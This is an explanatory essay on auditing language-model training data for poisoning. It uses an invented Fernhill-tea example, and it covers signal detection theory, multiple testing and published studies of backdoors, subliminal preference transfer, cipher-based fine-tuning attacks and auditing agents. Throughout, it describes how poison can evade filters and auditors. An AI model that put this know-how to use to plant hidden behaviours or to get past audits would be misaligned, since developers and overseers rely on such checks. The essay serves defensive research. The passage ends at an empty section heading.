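# Does telling an auditor how an attack works help it find poisoned training data?

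## What does an auditor of training data look for, and what can it be told?

Data poisoning is the deliberate alteration of a model's training data to give the model a behaviour its developer did not intend. The behaviour is usually hidden, and the model works normally except on a certain topic or cue. Language models are vulnerable because they learn from text that other people wrote. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, a model learns to predict text from an enormous corpus, much of it from the web, where almost anyone can publish. In fine-tuning, developers turn the model into an assistant or prepare it for a particular job by training it on a smaller set of examples, commonly pairs of an instruction and a good response. An attacker can insert material at either stage.

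Developers can check the data before training, or the model after it. The auditor doing the checking may be a person, a program, or another language model working from written instructions. Those instructions can range from "look for anything odd" to a complete account of the attack. A complete account should help the auditor find the attack it describes. It is much less clear whether it also helps against an attack that nobody described, which matters more in practice because real attackers don't disclose their methods in advance.

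In an invented case, a travel company fine-tunes a chat model on 10,000 customer questions, each paired with an example answer. A contractor who supplies some of the pairs wants to sell Fernhill tea, and adds 200 in which the customer mentions rain and the answer deals with the question, then suggests a flask of Fernhill. The fine-tuned model handles questions about visas and train times as well as any other model, but brings up Fernhill whenever a customer mentions rain.

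Fernhill is the target, the person, topic or task towards which the poison changes the model's behaviour. Rain is the trigger, the word, phrase or situation that switches the behaviour on. The mechanism is how the poison was put into the data and how it is meant to work, in this case through extra pairs that openly display the behaviour. Attacks that share a mechanism but differ in target, trigger or wording belong to one attack family. For example, another contractor might use the same mechanism to sell boots to customers who mention mud.

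Researchers use "poisoning" more loosely than this. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) found that some apply the term only to changes to the data, while others include tampering with the training procedure. Some attacks also have no separate trigger. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) studies poison tied to a whole task. In the travel assistant example, this would mean recommending Fernhill in every packing list.

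The mechanism can also be much harder to see than the contractor's. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) instructed one model to love a target, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan, and had it write short answers to everyday questions. They then removed every answer with a detectable reference to the target. The remaining answers looked like data for training a model to be brief. For example, when asked to explain what an API is, the model had written "A software intermediary." Other models fine-tuned on such answers still came to favour the target. In the tea case, the contractor would hand over thousands of curt replies about luggage and trains that never mention tea.

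### Where an auditor can look

The simplest audit reads one training sample at a time. It would easily catch the contractor's original 200 pairs, because a brand of tea is out of place at the end of an answer about Lisbon in November. It does badly when each sample is harmless by itself. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) assembled eight such attacks, all of which got past ordinary content moderation of the dataset. In one, the training data taught the model a cipher that it would later use to answer harmful requests.

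An auditor that examines the whole dataset can find patterns that no single sample shows. One filter that Draganov and colleagues tested compares how often each word occurs in the suspect data and in a reference dataset. Another has a language model read a thousand samples, note any suspicious themes, and then remove the samples that match them. Two hundred mentions of Fernhill would stand out under either filter.

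An auditor can miss poisoned data by testing it separately from the rest of the training set. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small model on 5,000 lists of numbers written by a copy of the same model that had been instructed to answer only in German. The lists contained no German, and every request for one included the name Michael. The fine-tuned model never answered in German. The researchers then mixed the same lists with 100,000 clean ones, written without the instruction and for users with other names or no name. The model trained on this mixture answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, so adding clean data had strengthened the poison's effect. An auditor who trained a test model on the suspect lists alone would have seen no effect and passed them as harmless.

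Finally, the auditor can examine the trained model by questioning it, comparing its answers with those of the model it started from, or, with enough access, inspecting its internal workings. This can expose behaviour that left no visible trace in the data, but only after the developer has paid for the training run, and the auditor may never mention rain. Egler and colleagues found that several of their poisoned models looked fairly safe on a standard set of harmful requests, and that the poisoning showed only when the requests came in the form the attack required, such as the cipher.

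### What an auditor can know

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, offer the most carefully graded scale of auditor knowledge so far. They fine-tuned models to have a "secret loyalty", favouring a particular politician in narrow circumstances, and then audited them at five levels. At the lowest level, the auditor knows only that models can have hidden objectives. At the second, it knows that they can have secret loyalties. The next two levels each add one fact, either the trigger or the target, and the top level supplies both. Draganov and colleagues use two settings. Their "basic" defender is looking for poisoning but knows neither the mechanism nor the target, and their "oracle" defender knows both.

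Put together, and extended downwards to auditors that get no warning at all, these settings give a rough ladder.

| What the auditor receives | In the tea example | A study near this level |
|---|---|---|
| A request to rate the material | "How concerning is this conversation, from 1 to 5?" | Lamerton and Roger's check of training data |
| A warning | "Somebody may have poisoned this dataset." | Draganov and colleagues' basic filters |
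| The attack family | "Somebody may be promoting a brand covertly." | Lamerton and Roger's "secret loyalty" level |
| The mechanism | "The attacker added answers to one kind of question, all carrying the same planted content." | Sun and colleagues' audit of trained models |
| The target or the trigger | "The brand is Fernhill", or "It happens when customers mention rain." | Lamerton and Roger's two single-fact levels |
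| Everything, with examples | All of the above and some poisoned pairs | Draganov and colleagues' oracle judge |

The auditors in the top two rows are generic, and those from the third row down are informed. The order is only approximate, because knowing the target is not strictly more than knowing the mechanism. The two facts help against different attacks. Knowing the word "Fernhill" would help against any scheme to promote Fernhill, whatever method the contractor used, but would not help with the boots. A description of the mechanism that left out the brand would apply to both tea and boots, but could be useless if an attacker switched to the curt-replies method. Whether a study finds that "knowledge of the attack" helps may therefore depend on which of these facts the auditor had.

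### Information and access

What an auditor knows is also separate from what it can inspect and which tools it has. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, makes this distinction for attackers, classifying them by their capabilities and access and, separately, by their knowledge. Studies of auditors do not always make the distinction, and their vocabulary can obscure it. Lamerton and Roger use "affordance" for what the auditor knows, while Egler and colleagues use it for the auditor's tools.

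Sun and colleagues are unusually explicit about what their auditor can see and what it knows. It can prompt the model before and after fine-tuning and see the probabilities of the most likely next words, but it cannot see the weights or the training data. It has a list of 141 candidate tasks, one of which is poisoned, but no hint as to which. The list itself helps a fair amount, since an auditor without it would first have to think of tasks such as writing packing lists.

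Access alone can change an auditor's results a great deal. Egler and colleagues asked a language model to investigate a fine-tuned model and score its risk from 0 to 10. They never described the attacks to the auditor, and they varied only its tools. With the alarm threshold set so that 1% of audits of benign models raised an alarm, the auditor caught 1.4% of the attacks when it could only question the models, 23.1% when it could only read the training data, and 56.2% when it had every available tool. An auditor can also use its access to learn how an attack works. In one audit, it worked out a cipher from three training examples and then used the cipher to question the fine-tuned model. An auditor given only a general brief but good access to the data may therefore learn most of what an informed auditor is told at the start.

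The two oracle settings in Draganov and colleagues mix two factors, what the auditor is told about the attack and what data it can access. The oracle language-model judge receives a description covering the target, the mechanism, the model that wrote the data and some overt examples. The oracle word counter receives no description but has better access. It can compare the suspect dataset with a clean version of the same dataset, while the basic word counter has only ordinary instruction data for comparison. A real developer would hardly ever have the clean version.

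### Hits, false alarms and rare poison

The true positive rate is the share of poisoned items that the auditor flags. The false positive rate is the share of clean items that it flags. Both rates rise if the auditor lowers its threshold, the level of suspicion at which it flags an item, but this doesn't make it better at telling poisoned items from clean ones. Precision is the share of flagged items that are poisoned.

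Attack success rate measures how often the trained model shows the planted behaviour when tested, rather than how well the auditor finds poison. For the travel assistant, it would be the share of answers to questions about rain that mention Fernhill. Draganov and colleagues asked each model fifty variants of "Name your favourite ..." and counted the answers that named the target. A filter can have a high true positive rate without lowering the attack success rate, if the poison it misses is enough to plant the behaviour.

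The meaning of a false positive rate also depends on what counts as one item. Egler and colleagues count each audit of a whole fine-tuned model, and their 1% rate amounts to one alarm in a hundred audits of five benign models. When a filter is run on a corpus, each document is an item, and there may be millions.

That is where rarity starts to bite. Take a corpus of a million documents, 250 of them poisoned, and an auditor with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. It flags 225 of the 250. It also flags 1% of the 999,750 clean documents, or about 10,000. The precision is

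225 / (225 + 9,998) ≈ 0.022,

so about 2% of the alarms are right. For half of them to be right, with the same 225 hits, the auditor could afford to flag only one clean document in about 4,400.

How much this matters depends on what the developer does with the flagged documents. Deleting them removes 1% of the corpus, a loss the developer probably won't notice. But to find out whether anyone has attacked, and how, the developer would have to read about 10,000 documents, and a clean corpus of the same size would have produced almost the same set.

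The same effect appeared when Lamerton and Roger had a language model rate each conversation in samples of 100 training conversations from 1 to 5 for how concerning it was. With 12.5% of the data poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the top rating were poisoned. At 6.25% it was three of five, and at 3.125% it was one of three. The counts are tiny, but precision fell as expected from the arithmetic.

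The figure of 250 comes from Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They pretrained 72 language models, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, on corpora that grew with the model from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). To make the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, they mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each corpus. The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, although the largest models trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens.

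The auditor's task is easier in the million-document corpus than it would be in the largest one. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens. If clean documents were about as long, the largest corpus would hold about 155 million of them, and the same auditor would raise about 1.5 million false alarms while correctly flagging 225 poisoned documents.

Gibberish is simple to plant, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether it would survive the training that turns a raw model into a realistic assistant. Anthropic, which took part in the study, said it was unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours. Later work makes 250 look less like a constant. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a more dangerous behaviour in pretraining that survived clean post-training, though it became very weak when the poison was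 scarce. For the hidden preferences that Draganov and colleagues studied, the outcome depended on the percentage of poison rather than the absolute number, and 2,000 poisoned samples among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000.

If the figures for gibberish do hold, the auditor in the worked example stops the attack, because only 25 poisoned documents get through and 100 were too few for the attack to work on any model tested. Anthropic thinks poisoning somewhat favours defenders in general, because the attacker must choose the poisoned samples before the defender inspects them. But documents are easy to produce, so an attacker who expected this filter could plant 2,500, and 250 would get through. This is why Hu and colleagues say that filters on pretraining data need a true positive rate close to 100%.

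## What can knowledge of the attack add in principle?

An auditor that has read a description of an attack will probably flag more items than before, and some of the extra items will be poisoned even if the description did not make the auditor better at recognising poison. Finding more poison is therefore weak evidence that the description helped, since the auditor may only have lowered its threshold for flagging.

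### Sensitivity and threshold

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint sights and sounds, separates these two effects. It assumes that every item gives the auditor some amount of evidence of poisoning, and that the auditor flags the items whose evidence exceeds its threshold. Poisoned items give more evidence on average, but the amount varies among both poisoned and clean items. In the simplest version, the amounts for clean and poisoned items form two bell curves of equal width. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the centres of the curves, measured in standard deviations. If the curves coincide, d′ is zero and the auditor cannot tell poisoned items from clean ones at all, as *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* explains for signals in general.

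The two rates from an audit are enough to calculate it:

d′ = z(true positive rate) − z(false positive rate).

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(20%) is −0.84 and z(1%) is −2.33. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies the same formula to language models that must decide when to act.

Suppose a generic auditor catches 20% of the poison with a false positive rate of 1%. Its d′ is z(20%) − z(1%) = −0.84 + 2.33, or about 1.5. After reading a description of the attack, it catches 40%, but its false positive rate rises to 4.1%. Its d′ is now −0.25 + 1.74, which is still about 1.5. In a corpus of a million documents with 250 poisoned ones, it would go from 50 hits and 10,000 false alarms to 100 hits and 41,000 false alarms. It could have achieved the same result without the description by lowering its threshold for flagging documents.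 If it had caught 40% while keeping its false positive rate at 1%, d′ would have risen to about 2.1, meaning it had become better at telling poisoned documents from clean ones. A single accuracy score hides this difference, as *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) points out for language models that check other models' work.

Some evidence suggests that a bare warning mostly moves the threshold. *Represented but misread* (2026) tried to change how readily language models gave a certain answer, for example by stating how common that answer was. Over 72 comparisons, d′ changed by 0.14 on average, in no consistent direction. In the 14 comparisons where the models' answers had room to move, the threshold shifted reliably every time and d′ only three times. A warning that somebody may have poisoned the dataset gives similar information, so it would probably have a similar effect, although reading training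 data is harder than the judgments in that study.

Information about what to look for seems to help more than mere expectation, at least for people. In *Object detection in natural scenes*, naming the category of an object in advance raised people's d′ from 1.31 to 1.54. This modest gain would raise the share caught from about 15% to 22% at a false positive rate of 1%. *Stimulus expectation alters decision criterion but not sensory signal* suggests a reason for the difference. Its participants changed their threshold when they expected a stimulus, but their sensitivity stayed the same. In earlier experiments where a cue had raised d′, the cue had also told people which features were relevant.

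The formula for d′ assumes that the two curves have equal widths, which is often untrue for language models. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) tested how well three models told correct answers from incorrect ones over 168,000 trials. The widths were unequal for all three, and most unequal for the models tuned to follow instructions. If an auditor with a width difference typical of those models lowered its threshold enough to raise its false positive rate from 1% to 4%, it would catch about 31% of the poison instead of 20%. The formula would then give a d′ of 1.2 instead of 1.5, although the auditor's sensitivity had not changed. Comparing auditors at the same false positive rate is safer, because the one that catches more poison at that rate is better there whatever the shape of the curves.

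### The price of not knowing where to look

A description of the attack can help an auditor by showing where to look. How much it helps depends on how many other places the auditor would have had to check.

Suppose an auditor measures 100 features of a dataset, such as the length of its answers and how often it mentions brands or the weather. The features vary independently across clean datasets, and the auditor knows how much each one varies. Poison raises one feature by three standard deviations and does not change the other 99. The auditor will accept false alarms on up to 1% of clean datasets.

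Rare poison can realistically raise a feature's count by three standard deviations. If about 7,000 clean documents in the million-document corpus have a feature, independently of one another, its count has a standard deviation of about √7,000, or 84, across clean corpora. If all 250 poisoned documents also have the feature, they raise the count by 250, or about three standard deviations.

An auditor who is told which feature to check tests only that one, and raises an alarm if it is more than 2.33 standard deviations above normal. A clean dataset exceeds this level 1% of the time, and the poisoned one 75%. A generic auditor has to check all 100 features. If it used the same level for each, 63% of clean datasets would set off at least one alarm. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 1% false-alarm rate equally among the tests, so each feature gets 0.01%. This raises the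 alarm level to 3.72 standard deviations, and the auditor then catches the poison only about 24% of the time.

An auditor told a wrong feature, and checking nothing else, sees only ordinary variation. It raises an alarm 1% of the time, by luck. If the description is right with probability p, relying on it beats a full search when

0.75p + 0.01(1 − p) > 0.24,

that is, when p is above about 31%. A description can therefore be wrong more often than right and still be worth following.

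The auditor can do both, using part of its allowance for false alarms to test the named feature and the rest to search all 100.

| How the auditor spends its 1% | Caught if the description is right | Caught if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All on the named feature | 75% | 1% |
| Half on the named feature, half on the search | At least 66% | 19% |
| A tenth on the named feature, the rest on the search | At least 46% | 23% |
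| All on the search | 24% | 24% |

The search figures leave out chance alarms from features the poison did not touch, which add less than one percentage point. An equal split does better than a plain search if the description has more than about a 10% chance of being right. The auditor should rely entirely on the named feature only when that chance exceeds about two-thirds.

Geneticists face the same choice when they test hundreds of thousands of genetic variants for a link to a disease and already have some idea which are likely. Roeder and Wasserman (2009), in *Genome-Wide Significance Levels and Weighted Hypothesis Testing*, analysed a method that gives each test a weight, raising the allowance for promising tests and lowering it for the others. The weights must average one. In the equal split above, the named feature has a weight of 50.5 and each other feature 0.5. Roeder and Wasserman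 showed that a few large weights bring big gains if they are well placed and do very little harm if they are not, as long as the remaining weights stay close to one. In the third row of the table, for example, the auditor risks losing about one percentage point for a chance to gain 22.

The example somewhat favors the informed auditor, because the description helps most when the shift is close to three standard deviations. With a shift of one, the informed auditor catches 9% and the generic one about 1%, so neither is much use. With a shift of six, both catch at least 99%. The alarm level rises slowly as more features are checked, from 3.7 standard deviations for 100 features to 5.6 for a million, so a generic auditor can search very widely and still find any signal that is strong enough. But it misses many signals of moderate strength. With 10,000 features and a shift of three, it catches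 about 4%, while an auditor told which feature to check catches 75%.

A description that only narrows the search has intermediate value. If knowing the attack family cuts the 100 features to ten, the auditor catches 46%.

Knowledge of the attack doesn't help if the poison shifts no feature that the auditor can measure. Even an auditor told everything about the attack would then raise an alarm on 1% of poisoned datasets and 1% of clean ones. The curt answers in *Phantom Transfer* are an obvious candidate for this case. Dilution can have nearly the same effect. In a corpus of 155 million documents, the feature found in 7,000 of every million would occur in about 1.1 million, with a standard deviation of about 1,000. The same 250 poisoned documents would shift the count by a quarter of a standard deviation, and an auditor told exactly what to count would catch them about 2% of the time. To do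 better, the auditor would need a description of something rarer, such as a particular brand appearing together with rain.

### Why no test is strong against everything

A generic auditor might hope for a better way to search than the crude Bonferroni correction. Its job is close to that of a goodness-of-fit test, which checks whether data came from a given distribution without specifying the alternatives. Janssen (2000) proved in *Global Power Functions of Goodness of Fit Tests* that every such test works well against deviations in only a limited number of independent directions and is almost useless against deviations of limited size in all the others.

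The proof works like a budget. On clean data, a test with a false positive rate of α gives a verdict whose variance is at most α(1 − α). To detect a shift in some feature, the verdict has to correlate with that feature, which uses up part of the variance. Because the features are independent, the parts add up, and their sum cannot exceed the total. For M features and a shift of K standard deviations, the result is

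M(m − α)² ≤ α(1 − α)(e^(K²) − 1),

where m is the test's true positive rate for the feature it handles worst. With 100 features and a shift of three, the formula allows up to 91%, so it rules out very little, and some cleverer method might beat the Bonferroni correction by a good margin. With 10,000 features, however, no test of any kind can guarantee more than 10%, and with a million no more than 2%. An auditor told the right feature still catches 75%.

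A generic test is therefore more sensitive to some deviations than to others, whether or not anyone chose them. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard tool for detecting any difference between two distributions, is roughly most sensitive to shifts in the median. Janssen advises statisticians to find out which deviations the tests in their software detect best, and to choose the test according to the deviations that matter in the experiment. Letting the data decide where to look does not remove the problem, since Janssen (2003), in *Which power of goodness of fit tests can really be expected*, found that no such adaptive test is superior overall.

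More data usually removes the advantage of knowing how the attack works. If the deviation stays the same size as the sample grows, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test will eventually detect it, whatever its direction. But if the attack needs only a fixed number of poisoned documents, the deviation shrinks as the corpus grows, as in the 155-million-document example.

*On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) studies the same question for backdoors, hidden behaviours that a trigger switches on. It compares four detectors. The least informed has the trained model and some clean samples, and the second has the training data instead of the model. The third knows the exact distribution of clean data, and the best informed also knows the distribution of the poison. A detector that knows both distributions only has to choose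 between two known possibilities, and its lowest achievable error depends only on how much they differ. A detector that knows the clean distribution but nothing about the poison is far worse off. If data points can take infinitely many values, then for every such detector there is some combination of clean data and poison on which it does no better than a coin toss.

For example, suppose clean data are cards drawn at random, with replacement, from a deck of astronomically many different cards, while the attacker draws only from a secret thousandth of the deck. An auditor who knows which cards are in that thousandth will soon notice too many of them, but to one who knows only the full deck, each card looks ordinary. That second auditor has no evidence of the attack until a card repeats, which will not happen if the deck is large enough.

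Pichler and colleagues calculated how large a training set must be before an error rate of 10% is possible. The minimum was about ten samples for a small table of flower measurements, 100,000 for a table of heart disease patients, and 10^116 for tiny black-and-white images of handwritten digits. They also built a small example in which an attacker who knew the detector replaced about half of 150 samples. The poison changed what a classifier would learn, but the one quantity the detector measured still looked normal.

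Their conclusion that designing universal detectors is "an exercise in futility" is too strong as practical advice, because the theorem lets the attacker move last and allows any clean data at all, including the featureless deck. Real text has a lot of structure, and a reader who knows nothing about the attack can still see that a flask of tea does not belong in an answer about visas. The paper also proves a more hopeful theorem for cases where the possible clean and poisoned data allow a detector to learn from clean samples to recognise whatever is foreign to them. With enough clean samples, such a detector can perform as close as one likes to one that knows the poison, so a description of the attack adds very little.

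### When is a pattern a backdoor?

Even a perfect search for unusual patterns would not be enough to identify poisoned data, because ordinary data is full of unusual patterns too. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) pasted hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and left the "cat" labels unchanged. A model trained on the collection was then more likely to predict "cat" whenever a hat appeared in a picture of something else. Cats in hats are rare but plausible, and nothing in the images distinguishes hats that an attacker added from hats that the cats were really wearing.

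An attacker may not need to add anything to the data. In the unaltered collection, tennis balls are so closely tied to their label that putting one into another picture can make a model label that picture "tennis ball". A detector that flagged the hats because of their effect on the model would also have to flag the tennis balls. Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that it is impossible to distinguish a trigger from a natural feature without assumptions about the data or the attack.

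The 200 Fernhill tea pairs are likewise poison because the travel company did not want them, and nothing in the dataset shows that. If Fernhill had been a sponsor whose tea the company wanted its assistant to mention on rainy days, the pairs would have been identical word for word.

Every defence therefore rests on an assumption, stated or not. Khaddaj and colleagues found four such assumptions in existing work, each of which can fail in a different way.

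| What the defence assumes | How the assumption fails |
|---|---|
| Poisoned and clean examples form separate groups in the model's internal representations | An attacker who knows about the defence can make the groups overlap |
| The trigger has a certain form, such as being small | A larger trigger can still look natural, as the hats do |
| Poisoned examples do not improve the model's accuracy on clean ones | Poisoned examples with correct labels can improve it |
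| Clean data has enough common, strong features for a model to do well on those alone | Many useful features are rare, so the defence can guarantee safety only against a few poisoned examples |

They proposed a fifth, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. A feature is strong if adding one more training example that has it greatly changes the model's output on other examples that have it. They argue that an effective trigger must be strong at some point, and that any stronger feature would itself make a better backdoor. To test this, they ran eight attacks on a set of small images and trained 100,000 models per attack on random parts of the data to measure the trigger's strength. In seven cases, a poisoned example outscored a clean one at least 97% of the time. In the eighth, this rate fell to 61% because the models had already trained on so much poison that a little more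 changed nothing. Training on smaller parts of the data raised it to 99%.

How well a defence worked depended on whether its assumption fitted the attack. When an attack poisoned 5% of the data using false labels, an undefended model classified only 11% of images with the trigger correctly. With two defences that look for separate groups, accuracy on these images was 11% and 13%. It was 85% with a defence that assumes poisoned examples don't help a model classify clean ones, and 84% with the strongest-feature defence. When the attack instead poisoned 10% of the data using correct labels, accuracy was only 71% with the first of these two defences but 85% with the strongest-feature defence. Building an assumption into a program is thus much like giving an auditor a description of the attack, and both work badly when the attack is of a different kind.

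These experiments used images and fairly simple programs. A language model reading text makes many assumptions about what people normally write and what a developer probably wants, even if its instructions mention only "something suspicious". The argument shows that such an auditor must rely on these assumptions, but it doesn't show that they are bad.

### Backdoors that no auditor can find

Cryptographers have constructed backdoors that auditors cannot detect even when they know how the attack works, but these backdoors are not planted through training data. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an untrustworthy company to train a model to decide on loans. The company delivers a model that works well, but keeps a secret key that lets it get any applicant's loan approved by changing their details very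 slightly.

One version of the backdoor builds a check for a digital signature into the model. An auditor who lacks the key and can only query the model cannot feasibly find a single input on which the altered model differs from the original. Another version, for a simpler class of models, withstands an auditor who has the training data and every weight. The company uses the agreed data and training method, and tampers only with the random numbers that the method needs. Both results assume, as is standard in cryptography, that computers cannot solve certain problems in a reasonable time. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) later extended undetectability to a large class of deep networks, where the backdoored and honest models are so alike statistically that more computing power would not help the auditor.

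Because the data in these attacks is clean, auditing it cannot show that a model trained by somebody untrusted is safe. But these attacks don't show that poisoned data can be undetectable in the same sense. The tea contractor controls only 200 of the 10,200 pairs and cannot choose the random numbers or the weights. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that poisoning affects a model only indirectly and can leave separable traces in its internal representations, and that no poisoning attack comes with a formal guarantee of undetectability.

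Goldwasser and colleagues also thought that a backdoor planted through data would probably be detectable, because defences that look for separate groups of examples inside the model have succeeded. This is only modestly reassuring. Those defences assume that poisoned examples form a separate group, and according to Khaddaj and colleagues, attackers who know about the defence can break that assumption. An auditor therefore can't count on finding such a backdoor, even though the attacker has no guarantee that it will stay hidden.

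The cryptographic backdoors also show that an auditor can know exactly how an attack works and gain nothing from that knowledge. The methods are public, and the proofs apply even to auditors who know the methods. Only the key would help, just as someone looking for the marked cards needs to know which thousandth of the deck the attacker used.

### Three conditions for a description to help

A description of the attack can improve an audit only if the poison leaves a signal in what the auditor sees, the auditor can use the description to compute that signal, and a generic search would have missed it.

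Whether an auditor can detect the poison depends on its access as well as on the attack. If the poison is detectable only across the whole dataset or in the trained model's answers, an auditor that reads samples one at a time will gain more from being able to examine those than from a better description of the attack.

Whether the auditor can compute the signal depends on how specific the description is. A short program can carry out "Count the answers that mention both rain and a brand of tea." "Somebody is promoting a brand covertly" narrows the search, but the auditor still has to work out which brands to count and in what circumstances. "The attacker chose a secret pattern" may be true without narrowing the search at all.

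A generic search can miss a signal that is too weak to stand out among everything else the auditor checks, or one that the auditor never thought to measure. It would probably not miss the original tea pairs or the cipher that Egler and colleagues' auditor worked out for itself.

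## How well does an auditor do with no description of the attack?

Egler and colleagues kept their auditor's instructions general, hoping that they would still work as attackers changed their methods. They told the auditor, a 2025 language model called Claude Sonnet 4, to look for risks that fine-tuning had introduced, form and test specific hypotheses about them, and finish with a risk score from 0 to 10. For each set of tools, it audited eight malicious fine-tuned models and five benign ones, 20 times each.

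The instructions named no attack, but they did indicate what kind of harm mattered, above all whether the model still refused harmful requests. An auditor with these instructions might well have given the Fernhill travel assistant a low score, because recommending tea does little harm. The tool descriptions also gave a small hint by mentioning ciphers and trigger strings. And the auditor's own training data probably described some of the attacks, which Egler and colleagues suggest is why a dataset with a backdoor received some of the highest scores. Their results are therefore better evidence about unannounced attacks of a known kind than about entirely new ones.

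The auditor could read the training data one example at a time, or have another model go through it in blocks of 100 and copy out suspicious lines. It could ask the fine-tuned model and the original the same question, and write and run code. It could also run a standard test of 330 harmful requests or a tailored version of it. In the tailored version, the auditor chose the model's instructions and could alter the requests and answers, for example by encoding and decoding them.

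| Tools | Attacks caught with no false positives | At 1% false positives | At 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions only | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Standard test only | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Data only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Questions and data | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Questions, data and standard test | 1.9% | 35.6% | 58.8% |
| Questions, data and tailored test | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
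| Questions, data and summaries | 41.9% | 43.7% | 51.1% |
| Questions, data, tailored test and summaries | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| All of these and code | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

Small differences in the first two columns mean little, and even some large ones are misleading, because a false positive rate of 1% is a single false alarm. With every tool available, a threshold of 9 produced one false alarm and caught 56.2% of the attacks. Raising the threshold to 10 avoided the false alarm but cut the true positive rate to 6.2%, because most of the attacks caught had scored exactly 9. Without the ability to run code, the auditor caught only 4.2% of the attacks at a false positive rate of 1%, but at 5% it did almost as well as with every tool. Running code probably helped much less than the gap between 4.2% and 56.2% suggests.

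The advantage of seeing the data is better supported. Even at a 5% false positive rate, an auditor that could only question the models caught 6.9% of the attacks, while one that could only read the data caught 43.1%.

### Auditors that write their own description

The data helps so much because it gives the auditor ideas to test. In one audit, the dataset contained ten harmless examples that each began with the same instruction to be absolutely obedient. The auditor suspected that this instruction was a trigger and ran the tailored test with and without it. The fine-tuned model gave harmful answers to 84% of the requests with the instruction and 10% with an ordinary instruction in its place. The original model gave no harmful answers, even with the suspected trigger.

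The auditor ran a small controlled experiment, first changing the instruction while keeping the model the same, then changing the model while keeping the instruction the same. Starting from a general warning, it found the trigger and the behaviour and got a fair idea of the mechanism, in effect producing its own description of the attack.

An auditor can only detect an attack without a description if the data contains clues it can find and interpret. Another malicious dataset contained the same ten obedience examples among 990 ordinary ones, and an auditor reading a few lines at a time usually missed them. It succeeded once it had the summaries, which covered every line. A code hidden in verse was harder than the simple letter-for-letter cipher, because the auditor had to keep track of words over long passages to read or write it.

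The hardest attack used lists of numbers written by a misaligned model, much like the lists that taught a model to answer in German. When the auditor caught this attack, its reason was often doubtful. In one report, it argued that training on number lists had made the model vulnerable to harmful requests in the form of sequences, and gave a score of 6. But the fine-tuned model had given harmful answers in 4.3% of the standard test, slightly less often than the original model, at 5.3%. The auditor had followed the same procedure as in the obedience case but found nothing useful in the lists. It could not have learned from the numbers that a misaligned model had written them, but a description could have included that fact.

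### Why benign models set off alarms

Some of the false alarms pointed to real problems. Even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards, and an auditor with good tools will sometimes notice. One benign model, fine-tuned on a general set of instructions, listed ways to destroy property when the auditor asked in a simple letter code. The original model decoded the same request and refused. Another benign model, fine-tuned on Kashmiri text, occasionally failed to refuse harmful requests, though its answers were not very coherent or useful.

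The subject of the data caused other alarms. One dataset contained insecure code meant for teaching. It did not make the model misbehave more generally, but an attacker could conceivably have used the model to get code for break-ins. The auditor also gave high scores to a model trained on data about proteins and diseases, because it mistook the data for false medical information.

Giving the auditor more tools made this problem worse in one respect, because the tools also helped it break down the safeguards of benign models. Egler and colleagues concede that a strong enough auditor can get harmful answers out of almost any model, so harmful answers alone do not prove an attack. Knowing how the attack works might help the auditor rule out damage that does not fit it, whereas a generic auditor has to treat every weakness as possible evidence.

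### Combining ten audits

Egler and colleagues also had ten auditors examine the same model independently. An eleventh then read their final assessments, looked through the full records of their work and investigated further. Only the eleventh auditor's score was used. The auditors could only question the models and read the data. With no false positives, the true positive rate rose from 5.6% for a single auditor to 49.4% for the combined audit.

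Most of this gain probably came from removing flukes. A single auditor can fixate on a few odd examples, and scores for the same model varied from one audit to the next. If the developer tolerates no false alarms, the threshold has to be above the highest score of any benign model, so one erratic audit of a benign model can raise it enough that poisoned models are missed.

Suppose each audit of a benign model has a 3% chance of going badly wrong. The chance that at least one of 100 audits does is 95%. Now suppose a combined audit goes wrong only if three or more of its ten audits do. If the errors are independent, the chance of this is about 0.3%, and 100 combined audits have roughly a three-in-four chance of producing no false alarm. The eleventh auditor did more than count votes, but it could also discount an isolated mistake.

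The figures for higher false positive rates fit this explanation. When the developer tolerated 5% false positives, flukes mattered less, and combining audits raised the true positive rate by a smaller amount, from 40.4% to 55.8%. Combining audits cannot do much about an error that all ten auditors share, or about an attack that none of them finds evidence of. A single audit with these tools cost about $1, and the fine-tuning cost $120 on average, so eleven audits would cost about a tenth as much as the fine-tuning.

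### Games with a hidden behaviour

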